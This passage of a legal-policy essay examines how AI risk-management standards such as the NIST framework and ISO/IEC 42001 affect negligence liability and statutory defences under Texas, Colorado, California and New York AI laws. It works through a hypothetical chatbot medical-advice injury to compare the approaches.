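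By this reasoning, an AI company could show that it followed ISO/IEC 42001 and still lose a lawsuit. It also couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that no standard existed or that its competitors took the same risk. The NIST framework may help the injured person more than the company, because it is a public list of precautions the company could have taken.

Two well-known American cases show that a lawsuit about AI can proceed without a ruling on best-practice standards. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided which tests a careful company would have run. Also in May 2025, a judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over pursue a collective claim against Workday, which sells hiring software.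 That claim is about the software's effect on older applicants, so good risk management records would do little to rebut it.

### Texas

Four state laws show how differently legislators have used standards.

| Law | Applies from | Role of standards |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | Part of a defence |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | No defence, unlike the 2024 act it replaces |
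| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers must publish how they use them |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Close to California's |

The Texas act bans a short list of practices, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general enforces it and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The penalty for a violation that a company can't fix is $80,000 to $200,000.

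Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a company can use the defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. It doesn't need a framework if it learns of the violation from a complaint, from its own testing or by following a state agency's guidelines. Some summaries make the defence sound broader than it is. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's guide, treats substantial compliance with the NIST profile as enough by itself.

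The defence will probably matter less than its publicity suggests, because most of the bans depend on intent. Under the Texas act, unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. An employer whose software shortlists women at two-thirds of the rate for men would therefore not break the act on that evidence alone, and would not need a defence. It might need one if an internal audit found that a manager had set up the software to exclude women.

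The Texas act refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so when NIST revises the profile, the conditions for protection change without a vote in Texas. If NIST removes the material on misinformation, as the White House's instructions imply, companies will be able to get the same protection by doing less.

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act went further than the Texas one by requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, whether or not anyone intended it. Companies that used such systems could show reasonable care by running a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

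The act also had a separate defence. IRMI, an insurance publisher, sets out what a company had to prove:

- it had found and fixed the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review
- it otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, or with a comparable framework

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) limited the defence to cases that the attorney general brought. A rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law, and the company's compliance would not have blocked the claim.

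No company got to use this defence. Legislators delayed the act until June 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the state prepared a replacement. The governor signed that replacement on 14 May.

The new act drops the defence, the duty of care and the compulsory risk programme. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide where commercially reasonable. In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon welcomes "bright-line rules rather than papering defenses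 through assessments and risk frameworks".

Suppliers must also tell their customers about updates that are likely to change a system's results, which would help a small company that builds on someone else's model. But the new act still relies on human review, which is an unsettled practice. The reviewer must have training and authority, look at the underlying evidence, and not "default to the system output". A company can easily prove that it trained its reviewers, but it will find it much harder to prove that they exercise their own judgment. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people often followed biased recommendations.

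The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January, the day the act takes effect. In October the office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this promise is not binding and leaves businesses with "nothing concrete to plan against". The Chamber wants the duties to start at least 12 months after the rules are final.

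### California and New York

California's SB 53 leaves frontier developers to decide which standards to follow. The law applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. These companies must publish and comply with a safety framework. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

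A company could meet that requirement by explaining that it considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found it of little use for frontier models. The act doesn't specify whose agreement counts as "industry consensus", so the Frontier Model Forum's reports might qualify even though the companies wrote them.

The company has a firmer duty to follow what it has published. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists three grounds for a penalty: failing to publish the required documents, making false statements about risk, and breaking the company's own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

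Companies can change their frameworks, but they must review them every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. A company may therefore abandon a burdensome promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, if it explains why. It also has a reason to promise little, because it can break only the rules it has written down. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that much of the law requires practices that companies already claimed to follow.

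New York began with a tougher approach. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

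### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. In June 2026 a bill to override state AI laws was stuck in committee, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026).

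Federal pressure has had some effect anyway. The Justice Department challenged a diversity provision in Colorado's 2024 act, and the new act omits it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). When the governor of Texas signed HB 149, he told state agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law prohibited them from enforcing such rules.

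*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) had warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay the start of Colorado's new act, and the suit was continuing in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). But on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the act to apply from 1 January. If Congress overrode the state statutes without also barring negligence claims, companies would have fewer written duties, and more would depend on what juries consider reasonable.

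### One injury under each approach

Suppose a developer tests its chatbot under a recognised framework that calls only for tests with single questions. Researchers have already shown that chatbots can lose track of details in long conversations, and two competitors test for this. In March a user mentions that he is allergic to penicillin. Two hundred messages later, the chatbot advises him to take leftover amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, and he nearly dies. In June the framework's publisher adds long conversations to the tests. In July the developer's staff find the conversation during an internal review.

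If the user sues for negligence, the developer can use its compliance as evidence of care. The user can cite the published research and the competitors' tests, much as the court in the barge case relied on the one line that supplied radios. The June revision is weaker evidence, because the court would ask what a careful company would have done in March.

Hand later suggested a formula for such cases, in a 1947 opinion about another barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

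B < P × L

Suppose that each year, longer tests and the resulting fixes would cost $200,000 and prevent an average of four serious reactions, each causing a $250,000 loss. The expected loss is $1 million, so the developer should have run the tests whatever the framework required. In practice, a jury would have to estimate these figures from incomplete evidence, and another jury might reach a different verdict.

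A state could use wording similar to the Texas and Colorado defences for cases of careless medical advice, though neither defence was written for them. The result might then depend on which version of the framework counts as the latest. The developer complied with the version in force in March, but it complied with the July version only if it had already added the longer tests. Colorado's wording would also have required the developer to fix the fault. Neither defence would have stopped the user's own negligence claim.

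Ohio's 2018 data breach law offers stronger protection. A business that reasonably conforms to a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence against negligence claims over a breach, and when the framework changes, the business has a year to comply with the changes. Under a similar law for AI, the developer would probably win even though it could have known about the hazard, and the user would bear the loss caused by the error in the framework.

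California's SB 53 would not cover this injury, because its framework duties concern catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Suppose instead that long conversations weakened the chatbot's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The developer would still have kept to its framework if it had published a plan to test only single questions and carried it out. But if it had promised to test longer conversations and failed to do so, it could face a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

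### Should unsettled standards have legal weight?

The best argument for legal protection is that it encourages companies to look for their own faults. An employer that tests its hiring software for bias creates a record that a rejected applicant may later use in court. Without some protection, its lawyers may prefer that it not run the test. A defence for companies that find and fix a violation makes testing less risky. It also rewards firms that spend money on safety, and tells small firms more clearly what they have to do than a "reasonable care" standard does.

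The main AI frameworks set no threshold that an AI system must meet. If a legislature protected every employer that followed the NIST or ISO frameworks, an employer that chose a lenient limit on bias could be as safe from liability as one that chose a strict limit. The law would reward employers for their paperwork, and applicants would bear the harm from any bias the lenient limit allowed.

Legal protection for following a standard can also keep bad advice in use. If a statute had protected companies that followed NIST's old rule on changing passwords, a firm that dropped the rule after the 2010 study might have lost its protection until NIST changed its advice in 2017. Most firms would sensibly have kept the rule. A statute that refers to the latest version of a framework limits this problem, but companies then have to keep up with revisions, including ones made for political reasons.

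California also considered stronger protection. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, one version of the bill could have shielded developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models. The law that passed in 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent organisations assess AI systems, and the summary from the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, doesn't list any such shield. A certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been premature, because no one can yet prove much about a frontier model's safety.

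A more cautious option is to let good practice reduce a penalty without blocking an injured person's claim. Colorado's new act already does something like this. If a violation comes to light during an enforcement case, the court may consider that the company fixed it within 60 days of notice. Legislators could treat compliance with a framework the same way, but give no credit when the company knew about a hazard and ignored it. Companies would get less certainty than they want, but they would still have a reason to test their systems, and a gap in the framework would not leave the injured person without a remedy.
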